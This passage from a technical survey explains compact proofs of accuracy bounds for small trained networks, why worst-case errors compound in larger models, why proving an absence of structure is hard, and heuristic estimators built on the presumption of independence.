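Each number now contributes a separate term. If $g(5)$ is smaller than $g(20)$, replacing the 20 with another 5 makes the sum smaller, so the input 5, 5, 50, 30 is harder for the network than the original. If $g(20)$ is smaller, then 20, 20, 50, 30 is harder. A network that scores 50 above 49 on both of these simpler inputs must also do so on the original. The same holds for every other wrong answer.

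The last number has to stay fixed because it appears in every term, and the largest because it determines the correct answer. The proof can set all the other numbers equal, however long the list is. The real network also has the small terms that depend on order, and for these the proof assumes the least favourable order.

Checking two inputs in place of one reduces the total work because the checks are shared. The input 5, 5, 50, 30 also helps to settle every other input that combines 5 with something else. There are at most $64^3=262{,}144$ ways to choose the three numbers, which explains the name "cubic". The proof also computes the tables once and reuses them, so each check takes very little work. In total it needs about $2^{25}$ operations, four million times fewer than the exhaustive check.

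The guaranteed accuracy is 95.31% on average, compared with a true accuracy of 99.92%. Much of the gap arises because the proof counts a mixed input as correct only if all its simpler versions pass. If 2 of the 50 numbers below 50 fail as fillers, the proof counts only $(48/50)^2$, or about 92%, of the inputs with two fillers as correct, even if the network answers all the mixed ones correctly.

The amount of computation saved grows quickly with longer lists. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks, some of them on lists of 20 numbers. Exhaustively checking one of these would take about $2^{148}$ operations, which they estimate is $2^{70}$ times the computation used to train GPT-3, a large language model from 2020. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed 88.4% accuracy on average. For lists of five and ten numbers, it guaranteed 94.1% and 91.4%.

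Because the proof settles identifiable groups of inputs, weighting the groups differently also gives a bound for another input distribution, though possibly a poor one. All these bounds assume exact arithmetic, and Gross and colleagues left the effect of rounding to later work.

### Proofs that avoid the triples

The remaining 100 strategies never go through all combinations of three numbers. To manage this, they rely on more of the algorithm.

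Because attention depends almost entirely on a number's size and falls steeply as numbers get smaller, the proof can treat all numbers well below the largest as one group. It assumes that each has the most harmful copying effect of any number in the group. This doesn't work for inputs that contain a number just below the largest, so the proof counts the network's answers on those inputs as wrong.

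The near-identical rows of $A$ also allow proofs to use less computation. One pattern accounts for almost the whole table and is about 620 times as strong as the next, so some strategies compute only this pattern and bound the remainder instead of multiplying out the full table. Others do the same for $U$. Gross and colleagues found no substitute that took less computation for the copying table $V$. They knew that it copies, but not how the underlying weight matrices combine to produce the copying, so every proof still had to multiply them out.

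The table gives averages over the 151 networks. The last column measures how much each proof leaves unexplained, and we return to this measure below.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% | $2^{30}$ |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.31% | $2^{14}$ |
| Best sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |
| The same, without the averaging trick | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% | $2^{13}$ |
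| Simplified $A$ | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% | $2^{12}$ |
| The same, without the row-difference trick | $2^{22}$ | 28.4% | $2^{12}$ |
| Simplified $U$ | $2^{21}$ | 63.3% | $2^{13}$ |
| The same, without the row-difference trick | $2^{21}$ | 0.0003% | $2^{13}$ |

The two algebraic tricks in the table matter a great deal. The averaging trick helps to find the lowest value of a sum $f(x,y)+h(y,z)$ when trying every combination of $x$, $y$ and $z$ would take too much computation. Suppose $y$ is either 0 or 10, $f$ equals $-y$, and $h$ equals $y+1$ or $y-1$ depending on $z$. The true minimum is −1. Minimising the two parts separately gives −10 and −1, a total of −11, because the first minimum occurs at $y=10$ and the second at $y=0$. The trick is to add the average of $h$ over $z$, which is $y$, to the first part and subtract it from the second. The first part is then always 0 and the second is at least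 −1, so minimising them separately gives the true minimum.

The row-difference trick exploits the fact that adding the same amount to every candidate's score never changes the answer. An error matters only through the differences it creates between candidates. For a product of two matrices $P$ and $Q$, one can bound those differences without multiplying:

$$|(PQ)_{ij}-(PQ)_{ik}|\;\le\;\sum_{m}|P_{im}|\,\max_{j',k'}|Q_{mj'}-Q_{mk'}|$$

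Without this trick, the proof that simplifies $U$ guarantees a correct answer on only about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs. Gross and colleagues also tried simplifying each weight matrix behind $A$ separately, but the worst-case errors multiplied and made the guarantee vacuous.

### Understanding, length and tightness

The proofs suggest that understanding a network is closely related to compressing a proof about it. To measure understanding, Gross and colleagues count unexplained dimensions, which are the numbers one would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour if the assumptions behind the proof held exactly. The exhaustive check makes no assumptions, so it leaves 64 scores for each of $64^4$ inputs, or $2^{30}$ numbers. The cubic proof leaves only the three tables and two smaller ones for the effects of order, which together have 12,800 entries, or roughly $2^{14}$.

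Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. Gross and colleagues call the correlation "suggestive" and give no coefficient. It comes mainly from the large gaps between the exhaustive check, the cubic proof and the other proofs. The pattern is hard to see among the shortest proofs. Simplifying $A$ halves the unexplained dimensions compared with the best sub-cubic proof but takes slightly more operations. Proof length and the number of unexplained dimensions both grow with how much a proof has to enumerate, so part of the correlation is built in.

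There is firmer evidence that a more accurate interpretation gives a tighter bound. In some networks, $A$ is closer to a single pattern, so the simplified version describes them more faithfully. Gross and colleagues compared this closeness with the bound, using proofs of the same kind and about the same length. In the group of proofs with the clearest trend, closeness accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound between networks ($R^2=0.41$). With longer lists or a larger range of numbers, $R^2$ was between 0.22 and 0.42. The effect is modest. According to the fitted line, when the dominant pattern goes from 500 to 750 times as strong as the next, the bound rises from 54% to 59% of the true accuracy.

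Across all the strategies combined, the relationship reverses, and proofs that use more understanding have looser bounds. These proofs also compress the network more, which discards detail. Gross and colleagues identify this as Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

### Combining permutations

The method has since worked on a network with ReLU neurons. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks to combine rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 such rearrangements, and doing two in a row always has the same effect as a single one. Each network receives two rearrangements and has to name the result, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Each network has one hidden layer of 128 neurons.

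Wu and colleagues found structure that two earlier teams had missed in their explanations of how networks solve this task. Each neuron's weights correspond to points in space that the rearrangements shuffle among themselves, such as five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. If a network followed this scheme perfectly, its symmetry would give the correct answer the same lead on every input, and a single run would be enough to measure that lead.

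Their proof builds that idealised network from the real one, measures the lead, and bounds how far the two networks' scores can differ on each input. Wherever the lead is larger than this difference, the real network must also be correct. The interpretation is used only to suggest how to build the idealised network, so a mistaken interpretation can weaken the bound but can't make it false.

The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks. It took 0.75 seconds on average, not counting the time needed to find the interpretation, while running every input took 2.20 seconds. The average lower bound on accuracy across all 100 networks was only 50.4%. In the 55 networks whose weights had the expected structure, the average bound was 91.7%. In the other 45, Wu and colleagues found that part of the structure was missing, and the bounds were practically zero.

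A proof based on one of the earlier explanations gave a lower bound of 0% accuracy for every network. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may be this low because of wasteful steps in turning the explanation into a proof, so the result does not refute the explanation. They also tried to bound the networks' loss, which takes into account confidence as well as correctness, but got no meaningful result.

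### Addition as numerical integration

ReLU neurons are hard to summarise because each bends the function at a different place. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found a case where the bends add up to something simple. Their network is a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons that adds on a clock with 59 hours, so that 40 + 30 = 11. Earlier researchers had worked out what goes into the neuron layer and what comes out, but had checked the step in between only by running the network on every input.

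Yip and colleagues discovered that the neurons approximate an integral. For inputs $a$ and $b$ and a candidate answer $c$, it is

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\text{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\varphi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\varphi)\,d\varphi=\tfrac23\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big)$$

where $k$ is a multiple of $2\pi/59$. The right-hand side is largest when $c$ is the correct sum. Each neuron supplies one thin rectangle under the curve, much as students approximate an area by hand, and the network does this for four values of $k$ at once.

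Textbook calculus gives an error bound. The part of the curve that needs bounding is never steeper than a slope of 2, so a rectangle's height is off by at most twice the distance from the point where the neuron samples the curve. Adding up these errors takes one pass over the neurons and covers all inputs at once.

For the four values of $k$, Yip and colleagues proved upper bounds of 0.48 to 0.70 on the relative error, where any bound below 1 counts as non-vacuous. The actual error, which they found by trying every input, is 0.03 to 0.05. The bounds are 10 to 16 times the actual error, mainly because the proof does not account for how the errors of neighbouring rectangles cancel. They also cover only this calculation, not the accuracy of the whole network.

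### Attempts to reach larger networks

All these proofs depend on the real network being close to an idealised one. One can train the network further until it fits the existing description, instead of looking for a better description. Louis Jaburi, Ronak Mehta, Soufiane Noubir and Jason Gross pursued this idea in a paper on fine-tuning networks to match their interpretation, which *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists as forthcoming. A proof obtained this way would apply to the retrained network, not the original.

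A further obstacle is that people had to devise every proof by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) proposes a way to automate the work with a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that learns to describe the internal state at many layers using one shared list of features. Let $\varepsilon_l$ be a bound on the gap between the real state after layer $l$ and the crosscoder's description of it. The proposed proof computes these bounds layer by layer:

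$$\varepsilon_l = K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1}+\delta_l$$

Here $K_l$ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference, and $\delta_l$ is the new error the layer adds. Much of $\delta_l$ comes from features that interact by feeding into the same neuron. If one feature dominates a neuron, a proof can compute that feature's effect exactly and bound the effects of the others with little computation.

The experiments used TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. In a standard crosscoder, the dominant feature accounted for an average of 30% of the total input to a neuron. Penalising interactions during training raised this share to 80%, but the crosscoder's descriptions became about 20% less accurate. The resulting bounds are non-vacuous within a single layer of ReLU-type neurons but remain vacuous for the whole model.

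Other researchers have given up on covering all inputs. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) start from an observation about one input, such as which tokens receive the most attention, and prove that it still holds when the input changes slightly. This makes an interpretation more reliable near that input but, like local robustness, does not bound overall accuracy.

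The largest network in these studies with a non-vacuous bound on its overall accuracy has about 177,000 weights. Wu and colleagues trained it to combine 60 of the 120 rearrangements. About 46,000 numbers would describe it equally well, because some of its weight matrices affect the output only through their products. The transformer that Yip and colleagues studied is slightly larger, with about 212,000 weights, but their bound covers only one of its calculations. For comparison, Kimi K2 has more than five million times as many weights as Wu and colleagues' network.

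## Why worst-case errors grow and why absence of structure is hard to prove

For the small story-writing model, the crosscoder gave useful bounds within one layer and a vacuous bound for the whole network. Such a loss can occur even when every single error is small, because of the way a proof has to combine them. Gross and colleagues and the Alignment Research Center both treat this as a central obstacle to proofs about large networks. The argument runs as follows:

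1. An explanation of a trained network leaves some parts out. Each has a small effect that looks like noise, which researchers call a structureless error.
2. A proof has to hold whatever the omitted parts do, so it must assume that their effects combine in the most harmful way.
3. As a network gets wider and deeper, the most harmful combination grows much faster than the typical one.
4. For a large network the bound therefore becomes vacuous, unless someone proves that the errors do not conspire.
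5. Such a proof would have to establish an absence of structure, which is hard even in pure mathematics.

### Adding and multiplying small errors

Suppose an explanation predicts that the right answer leads every other answer by 2 points. It leaves out 1,000 small effects, each of which raises or lowers the lead by 0.01, depending on the input. At worst, all of them lower it at once. The lead then falls by 10, and the proof fails. If the signs are as good as random, most of the effects cancel, and the total is typically about

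$$0.01\times\sqrt{1000}\approx 0.32$$

A total of 2 or more would then turn up on fewer than one input in 100 million.

Anyone who wants to prove the smaller figure has to show how the effects relate to each other across all inputs. Let $S$ be their total and $\rho$ the average correlation between two of them, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. If each effect averages zero, the typical size of the total is

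$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[S^2]}=0.01\sqrt{1000\,(1+999\rho)}$$

This gives 0.32 for $\rho=0$ and 10 for $\rho=1$. A correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice in any single pair, already gives 1.05. Ruling out such a correlation pair by pair means bounding 499,500 correlations, each of which depends on the whole input distribution.

If every pair had zero correlation, Chebyshev's inequality would guarantee that the total reaches 2 on at most 2.5% of inputs. That is a reasonable bound on accuracy, but it is too weak to help with rare failures. The figure of one in 100 million holds only if no group of effects, however large, is related in any way.

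Errors also pass through later layers, which can magnify them. Take ten layers that each multiply their input by a square table of random weights, scaled so that a typical vector keeps its length. If the layers are wide, each one nevertheless stretches its least favourable direction by a factor of about 2. A proof that treats the layers separately has to multiply these factors:

$$2^{10}=1{,}024$$

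A vector chosen without regard to the weights comes out of the tenth layer at about its original length. According to random matrix theory, even the worst possible vector grows only about 5.3 times. This is because the direction that one layer stretches most does not generally line up, on leaving that layer, with the direction that the next layer stretches most. Multiplying the ten layers' maximum stretch factors gives 1,024, but a vector would grow that much only if every layer stretched it by the maximum, and no such vector exists.

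For purely linear layers, the easy remedy is to multiply the ten tables together and measure how much the result can stretch a vector. This doesn't work with ReLU neurons, because the product depends on which neurons are active. Each combination of active neurons has its own product, so the proof must again split into cases.

The crosscoder proof described earlier used the recursion $\varepsilon_l=K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1}+\delta_l$, which adds and multiplies errors at once. If each layer stretches by at most 2 and adds a new error of 0.01, the bound after ten layers is

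$$0.01\times(2^{10}-1)\approx 10.2$$

If the layers typically preserve length and the errors point in unrelated directions, the actual error is about 0.03. After 60 layers, the bound would be about $10^{16}$, while the typical error would still be below 0.1.

### The same growth in a trained network

A trained network's weights are not random, so its worst-case errors might grow less. The transformers that output the largest of four numbers provide one test of this. Their attention table $A$, which is close to a single pattern, is a product of four matrices.

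To save the work of multiplying the matrices out, one can replace each of them with its own main pattern and bound what is left over. For two matrices, with main patterns $P_1$ and $Q_1$ and remainders $p$ and $q$, the product is

$$(P_1+p)(Q_1+q)=P_1Q_1+P_1q+pQ_1+pq$$

The last three terms are errors, and with four matrices there are 15. The most troublesome ones multiply the large main patterns of some matrices by the remainder of another. If each remainder were a tenth as strong as its main pattern, the errors could add up to 46% of the product of the four main patterns, since $1.1^4\approx1.46$. That would happen only if every remainder lined up with its neighbours in the worst possible way.

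When Gross and colleagues tried this, their bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee on accuracy was trivial. The remainders were not aligned, but they knew no way to prove this without multiplying the matrices, which they had hoped to avoid. They speculate that in many cases there is no short, human-readable reason why errors don't compound from layer to layer. They suggest that heuristic guarantees about the typical case might replace worst-case guarantees.

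One failed shortcut in a small network cannot establish that speculation, but it does show that the gap between worst-case and typical errors appears in trained weights as well as random ones. The modular addition network had a milder version of this gap, because the proof about it did not account for how neighbouring errors cancel.

Parts of the network that an explanation leaves out cause a similar problem. The Alignment Research Center gives an example from an image classifier, in which one neuron responds to curves and feeds a later neuron that also responds to curves. The weights between them make the connection look obvious. To guarantee that a curve activates the later neuron, however, one would have to rule out an "anti-early curve detector", a neuron that responds to the same curves and cancels the signal. Researchers who study these circuits assume that there isn't one unless somebody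 finds one. A proof has to account for everything that every neuron feeding the later one might do when a curve is present.

### Why absence of structure is hard to prove

Exhibiting a pattern is enough to prove that it exists, but proving that there is none requires excluding every pattern that could matter, including those nobody has thought of. In 2024, the Alignment Research Center compared this problem to several famous ones in which a simple probabilistic argument gives a convincing answer but a proof seemed out of reach at the time.

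One example is the digits of π. If they behave like random digits, each digit from 0 to 9 should make up about a tenth of the total. The first million decimals contain 99,959 zeros, which is 41 short of a tenth, and chance alone would typically produce a difference of up to about 300. Mathematicians call a number normal if every digit, every pair of digits and every longer block appears as often as in a random sequence. As of 2024, they had not proved that π is normal, or even that it contains infinitely many zeros.

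Proving that a number is normal can be easy if its digits follow an obvious pattern. David Champernowne proved in 1933 that 0.123456789101112…, which lists the whole numbers in order, is normal. The pattern makes it possible to count the digits. The digits of π have no known pattern of that sort on which to base a proof.

The Collatz conjecture concerns a simple rule. If a number is even, halve it. If it is odd, triple it and add 1. Starting from 3, this gives 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1. A heuristic argument treats the halvings as random. Tripling an odd number and adding 1 always gives an even number, which one can then halve twice on average before it becomes odd again. Each round therefore takes three steps and multiplies the number by about ¾, so a typical starting number $n$ should reach 1 after about

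$$\frac{3\ln n}{\ln(4/3)}\approx 10.43\,\ln n$$

steps. A counterexample would need a sequence of odd and even numbers that defies these averages forever.

Proofs have come close to this estimate. ProofAtlas, a website for AI-assisted mathematics, lists a Lean-checked result from a September 2026 manuscript by Lech Mazur, which shows that at least a fixed fraction of all starting numbers reach 1 within $10.46\ln n$ steps. The result does not rule out rare exceptions, and ruling them out is also the hard part of proving that a network never fails. The full conjecture was still open in early December 2026, when the blogger Siggy attempted it in *Trying the Collatz Conjecture (while I still can)* (2026).

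Cryptographic hash functions are designed to have no visible structure. They turn a file of any length into a short string of bits that looks random, and nobody should be able to work backwards from the string to a matching file. A proof that some family of hash functions cannot be reversed efficiently would also prove P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check. Basu and Sabin (2026) report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* that this conjecture was unsettled in late November 2026, so the security of hash functions was unproved too. Confidence in them rests on the failure of many attempts to break them.

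Such confidence can be misplaced. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement names no algorithm, but it exempts the new American standards for encryption that can withstand quantum computers. The flaws are therefore probably not in common hash functions, which those standards use. According to the statement, the flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. Earlier experts had looked for structure and missed it. A proof would have ruled out this kind of error, and anyone who assumes without proof that a neural network lacks structure accepts the same risk.

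### Three ways to be without a proof

When a true statement has no known proof, there may be no proof at all, there may be only enormously long proofs, or there may be a short proof that nobody has found. These cases are easy to confuse, and complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems require, bears on each differently.

In any given system of axioms, some true statements have no proof. This can happen with questions about infinitely many cases. For instance, no algorithm can decide the analogue of the Collatz conjecture for every rule of a similar kind. But the properties discussed so far always have a proof if they are true. For a network with finitely many possible inputs, the proof can check every input. For a ReLU network with real-valued inputs, it can check every combination of active neurons, since there are only finitely many. A language model that can write notes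 to an unlimited external memory would be an exception, because it could run any computer program, and some true claims that a program never does a certain thing have no proof.

A more serious concern is that some true properties of ReLU networks probably have only very long proofs. This expectation rests on the conjecture that NP ≠ coNP, which implies that some true claims have no short proof, even though a single counterexample would refute any false claim of the same kind. Proving the conjecture would also prove P ≠ NP.

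Theorists have proved that certain methods of proof need enormous length, and one of their results concerns structureless problems in particular. Take a 3-SAT puzzle, the kind that a ReLU network can encode, with 100 variables and 1,000 randomly chosen clauses. Each clause excludes one in eight of the possible assignments, so the expected number of solutions is

$$2^{100}\times\left(\tfrac78\right)^{1000}\approx 10^{-28}$$

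So one line of arithmetic shows that a randomly drawn puzzle almost certainly has no solution. Proving this for a particular puzzle can be much harder. Many solvers in effect use resolution, a method that repeatedly combines two clauses into a new one. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that, for almost all random puzzles of this kind, the number of steps resolution needs grows exponentially with the number of variables. Computers can still finish such proofs for 100 variables, but not for many thousands.

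The theorem does not apply to stronger methods of proof, and in October 2026 AI systems discovered one that needs fewer steps in principle. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a method that counts the solutions of any 3-SAT puzzle with $n$ variables in $2^{o(n)}$ steps, where the exponent grows more slowly than $n$. This refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that no such method exists. A record of the calculation is a proof, so every unsolvable puzzle has a proof of less than exponential length.

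This has no practical value so far for actual puzzles. OpenAI announced a similar algorithm at about the same time, and Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even its best version is still an exhaustive search for every puzzle with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger puzzle.

Calculating an average property of a network can require solving a counting problem. In the ReLU network that encodes a puzzle, the output is zero exactly when every clause holds. If we set each of the $n$ variables to 0 or 1 at random, the probability of a zero output is the number of solutions divided by $2^n$. Computing that probability exactly is as hard as counting the solutions, and proving that it is zero means proving that the puzzle has no solutions.

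Until recently, the difficulty of counting also rested largely on conjecture. In November 2026 AI systems from Anthropic and OpenAI proved one important case, VP ≠ VNP, as Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The theorem concerns the permanent of a table of numbers. To compute the permanent, one chooses an entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiplies them, and adds up the products for all such choices. For a table of zeros and ones, this counts the ways of pairing rows with columns. The theorem shows that the number of additions and multiplications needed grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. It applies to calculations that use only those two operations. Computer programs can also inspect individual bits and branch, so the theorem does not show that counting is hard for programs in general.

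A safety claim seldom needs an exact average, and approximate averages may be much easier to prove. Many theorists expect that every efficient randomised algorithm has an efficient deterministic counterpart. If they are right, a deterministic calculation could estimate any network's failure rate to within, say, one percentage point. The record of that calculation and a proof that the method works would together form a proof of manageable length. This would not help with very rare failures, because these methods need more computation as the margin shrinks.

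Even when a short proof exists, it can be hard to find. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, and if P ≠ NP, no method finds short proofs quickly in every case. Mathematicians, and increasingly AI systems, can still find proofs because the statements they care about are not the worst cases and they have insight to guide the search.

### What AI provers change

AI has become so good at mathematics that "nobody can prove this" means much less than it did in 2024. OpenAI published 372 mathematical results on 6 October 2026. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) notes that people had understood almost none of the proofs. An Anthropic model found the core of the 3-SAT algorithm without human input, writing about 14 million tokens. In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, with a computer-checked proof of 17.4 million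 lines (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). A proof used to verify a network could be too long or too strange for people to follow, as long as a trusted program could check it.

Some of these results establish that something does not exist. VP ≠ VNP rules out every small algebraic calculation of the permanent, including those nobody has thought of. A day after that proof, OpenAI published another, showing that the number of operations needed to multiply two $n$-by-$n$ tables grows roughly as $n^{9/4}$ and that no method can lower the exponent. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson writes that he had never expected such a lower bound to be much easier than P ≠ NP. The long failure of human mathematicians therefore does not show that absence of structure is beyond proof.

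AI provers could be very useful for compact proofs, which people have so far had to devise by hand. A prover could try thousands of strategies on a single network and might discover why errors cancel in cases that people could not explain. It could also search for better general inequalities, which would tighten the bounds for many networks.

A prover cannot make the shortest proof shorter. Suppose the length of the shortest proof doubles with each additional neuron whose state is uncertain. A system that produces and checks proofs a million times faster could then handle only 20 more such neurons, since $2^{20}$ is about a million. This is no help for a model with billions of uncertain neurons. If proof length grew only in proportion to the number of weights, proofs might be feasible even for a model with a trillion weights.

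Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth for trained networks. The results on hard puzzles concern the worst case or purely random cases, and training produces neither. The mathematical successes are not a reliable guide either, because people usually conjecture a theorem after noticing a pattern, which suggests that there is a reason to find. There may be no particular reason why the small errors in a network don't reinforce one another on a given set of inputs. The no-coincidence conjecture, discussed later, concerns whether at least the striking regularities in a network always have a short explanation. A theorem also needs only one proof, whereas a network generally needs a new one each time developers retrain it.

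The events of 2026 have hardly changed expert opinion on whether long proofs are unavoidable. Aaronson put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 97% before AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, 95% afterwards, and 96% after the proof of VP ≠ VNP. The speculation by Gross and colleagues about trained networks is easier to test. If an AI prover found a short argument for why the errors in their attention table cancel, without multiplying out the matrices, that would count against the speculation. A failed search would be much weaker evidence for it, because the prover could have missed an argument that exists.

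## Heuristic arguments and the presumption of independence

A proof that the small errors in a network cancel has to rule out every way they might add up instead. Mathematicians who cannot prove a statement often settle for an estimate. They treat quantities as independent unless they know of a relation, calculate what follows, and revise the result if they later find one. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Christiano and colleagues asked whether such reasoning could be made as precise as proof, so that a computer could apply it to a neural network.

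The central rule is short. If one knows the averages of $X$ and $Y$ but nothing about how the two relate, one estimates the average of their product as

$$\mathbb{E}[XY]=\mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]$$

For events, the presumption of independence means multiplying their probabilities. Any other default would mean assuming a positive or negative correlation for no reason. Terence Tao set out much the same rule in 2012 for use in number theory, and the best-known example also comes from that field.

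### Counting twin primes

Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. To estimate how many pairs there are below a billion, start from the prime number theorem, by which a random number near $x$ is prime with probability of about $1/\ln x$. The chance that $x$ and $x+2$ are both prime is much harder to calculate, so one presumes independence:

$$\Pr(x\text{ and }x+2\text{ are prime})\approx\frac{1}{(\ln x)^2}$$

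Adding this up for every $x$ below a billion gives about 2.59 million pairs.

There are relations that this leaves out. Every prime above 2 is odd, so if $x$ is prime, $x+2$ is odd as well, which doubles its chance of being prime. Division by 3 works the other way. A prime above 3 leaves a remainder of 1 or 2, and if the remainder is 1, then $x+2$ is a multiple of 3. So $x+2$ avoids being a multiple of 3 only half the time, while an arbitrary number avoids it two-thirds of the time. This multiplies the estimate by ¾. With the similar factors for 5, 7 and all larger primes, the correction is

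$$2\times\tfrac34\times\tfrac{15}{16}\times\tfrac{35}{36}\times\cdots\approx1.32$$

The estimate rises to 3,425,308. The actual number of pairs is 3,424,506.

The same reasoning predicts with probability 1 that there are infinitely many twin primes, because the expected number grows without limit. Even so, the prediction is not guaranteed to be correct. The first step of the calculation also predicts infinitely many prime pairs of the form $x$ and $x+1$, but 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

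Christiano and colleagues therefore separate two sources of error. One is chance. For example, the simple estimate for the number of twin prime pairs between 10,000 and 10,100 is about one, but there happen to be four. The other is defeasibility, which means that someone may point out a relation that changes the estimate completely. The probabilities a heuristic argument produces cover only chance.

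To see how widely the method applies, they sampled Wikipedia's 105 articles on unsolved problems in number theory and judged that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn that this figure depends on their own sense of what is convincing. Without a formal standard, one can't measure how often equally plausible arguments lead to false conclusions.

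### What a heuristic estimator has to do

A proof checker takes a statement and a supposed proof, and returns "true", "false" or "don't know". A heuristic estimator takes a formula for some number $Y$ and a set of arguments $\Pi=\{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n\}$, and always returns a best guess, written $G(Y\mid\Pi)$. The estimator must run efficiently. It does not search for arguments itself, so the quality of its guess depends on the arguments people supply. For a neural network, $Y$ might be the failure rate, and the arguments would describe structure in the weights.

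*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with digits. Let $Y$ be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of $\sqrt{101},\sqrt{102},\dots,\sqrt{120}$. Without any arguments, each digit is estimated at 4.5, so the estimate of $Y$ is 90. The first argument is the computation $\sqrt{101}=10.049875\ldots$, whose sixth decimal digit is 5, so the estimate rises to $5+19\times4.5=90.5$. The second argument gives a digit of 4 for $\sqrt{102}$, and the estimate returns to 90. After all 20 arguments, the estimate is 78, which is the exact answer.

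The 2022 paper lists six conditions that a reasonable estimator should meet:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Constants | $G(c\mid\Pi)=c$ for any fixed number $c$ |
| Linearity | $G(aX+bY\mid\Pi)=a\,G(X\mid\Pi)+b\,G(Y\mid\Pi)$ |
| Respect for proofs | One can turn a proof that $X\ge0$ into an argument that keeps the estimate of $X$ at 0 or above, whatever other arguments one adds |
| Irrelevant arguments | An argument with no bearing on $X$ leaves the estimate of $X$ unchanged |
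| Repetition and order | Repeating or rearranging arguments changes nothing |
| Presumption of independence | If no argument gives a reason to think that $X$ and $Y$ are related, $G(XY\mid\Pi)=G(X\mid\Pi)\,G(Y\mid\Pi)$ |

The condition of respect for proofs makes heuristic estimation a generalisation of proof. Together with the conditions on constants and linearity, it ensures that any bound proved for $Y$ also holds for the estimate. Two of the conditions remain informal, because nobody has defined when an argument is irrelevant or when it gives a reason to think that two quantities are related.

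Even so, the conditions rule out some plausible estimators, such as one that returns the midpoint between the best proven lower and upper bounds. Let $A$ and $B$ each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. The midpoint estimates for $AB$, $A(1-B)$, $(1-A)B$ and $(1-A)(1-B)$ are then ½ each, which add up to 2. But one of the four products is always 1 and the others are 0, so their sum is 1, and the midpoint rule violates linearity. Estimating $A$ and $B$ at ½ and presuming that they are independent gives ¼ for each product, and so the right total.

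In 2022 Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that met all six conditions. They also preferred estimators that, like proofs, work forward from the network's definition, but the conditions do not express this preference. Sampling would count as a heuristic estimator under their definition, even though it does not explain the result. Banning randomness would not fix this, because one could run the network on a fixed list of random-looking inputs and learn just as little about the cause. They found no formal way to distinguish the estimators they preferred from ones like sampling.

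### Means, variances and covariances in a small network

A variant of the two-unit network from earlier shows how such an estimate improves. Its input $X$ follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Its hidden units are $a=\text{ReLU}(X)$ and $b=\text{ReLU}(-X)$, and its output is $\text{ReLU}(a-b)$. We want to estimate the average output.

The simplest method, mean propagation, passes only averages from layer to layer. Each hidden unit has a mean of 0.399, so $a-b$ has a mean of 0. Since $\text{ReLU}(0)=0$, the estimate is 0.

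This is too low, because ReLU removes the negative values of $a-b$ and keeps the positive ones, so they no longer cancel. To allow for that, one needs to know how much $a-b$ varies. Each hidden unit has a variance of 0.341. If the two are independent, the variance of $a-b$ is 0.682. For a normal quantity with mean 0 and variance $s^2$, the average after ReLU is $s/\sqrt{2\pi}$. Treating $a-b$ as normal therefore gives

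$$\frac{\sqrt{0.682}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx0.329$$

Now someone points out that the two units are never active together. The product $ab$ is then always 0, and the covariance is $0-0.399^2=-0.159$. This increases the variance of the difference:

$$\text{Var}(a-b)=0.341+0.341-2\times(-0.159)=1.000$$

The new estimate is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx0.399$, which is the true value because $a-b=X$. Covariance propagation applies the same method to larger networks. It passes means, variances and covariances through each layer, and treats the values as jointly normal whenever these quantities aren't enough to calculate the next ones.

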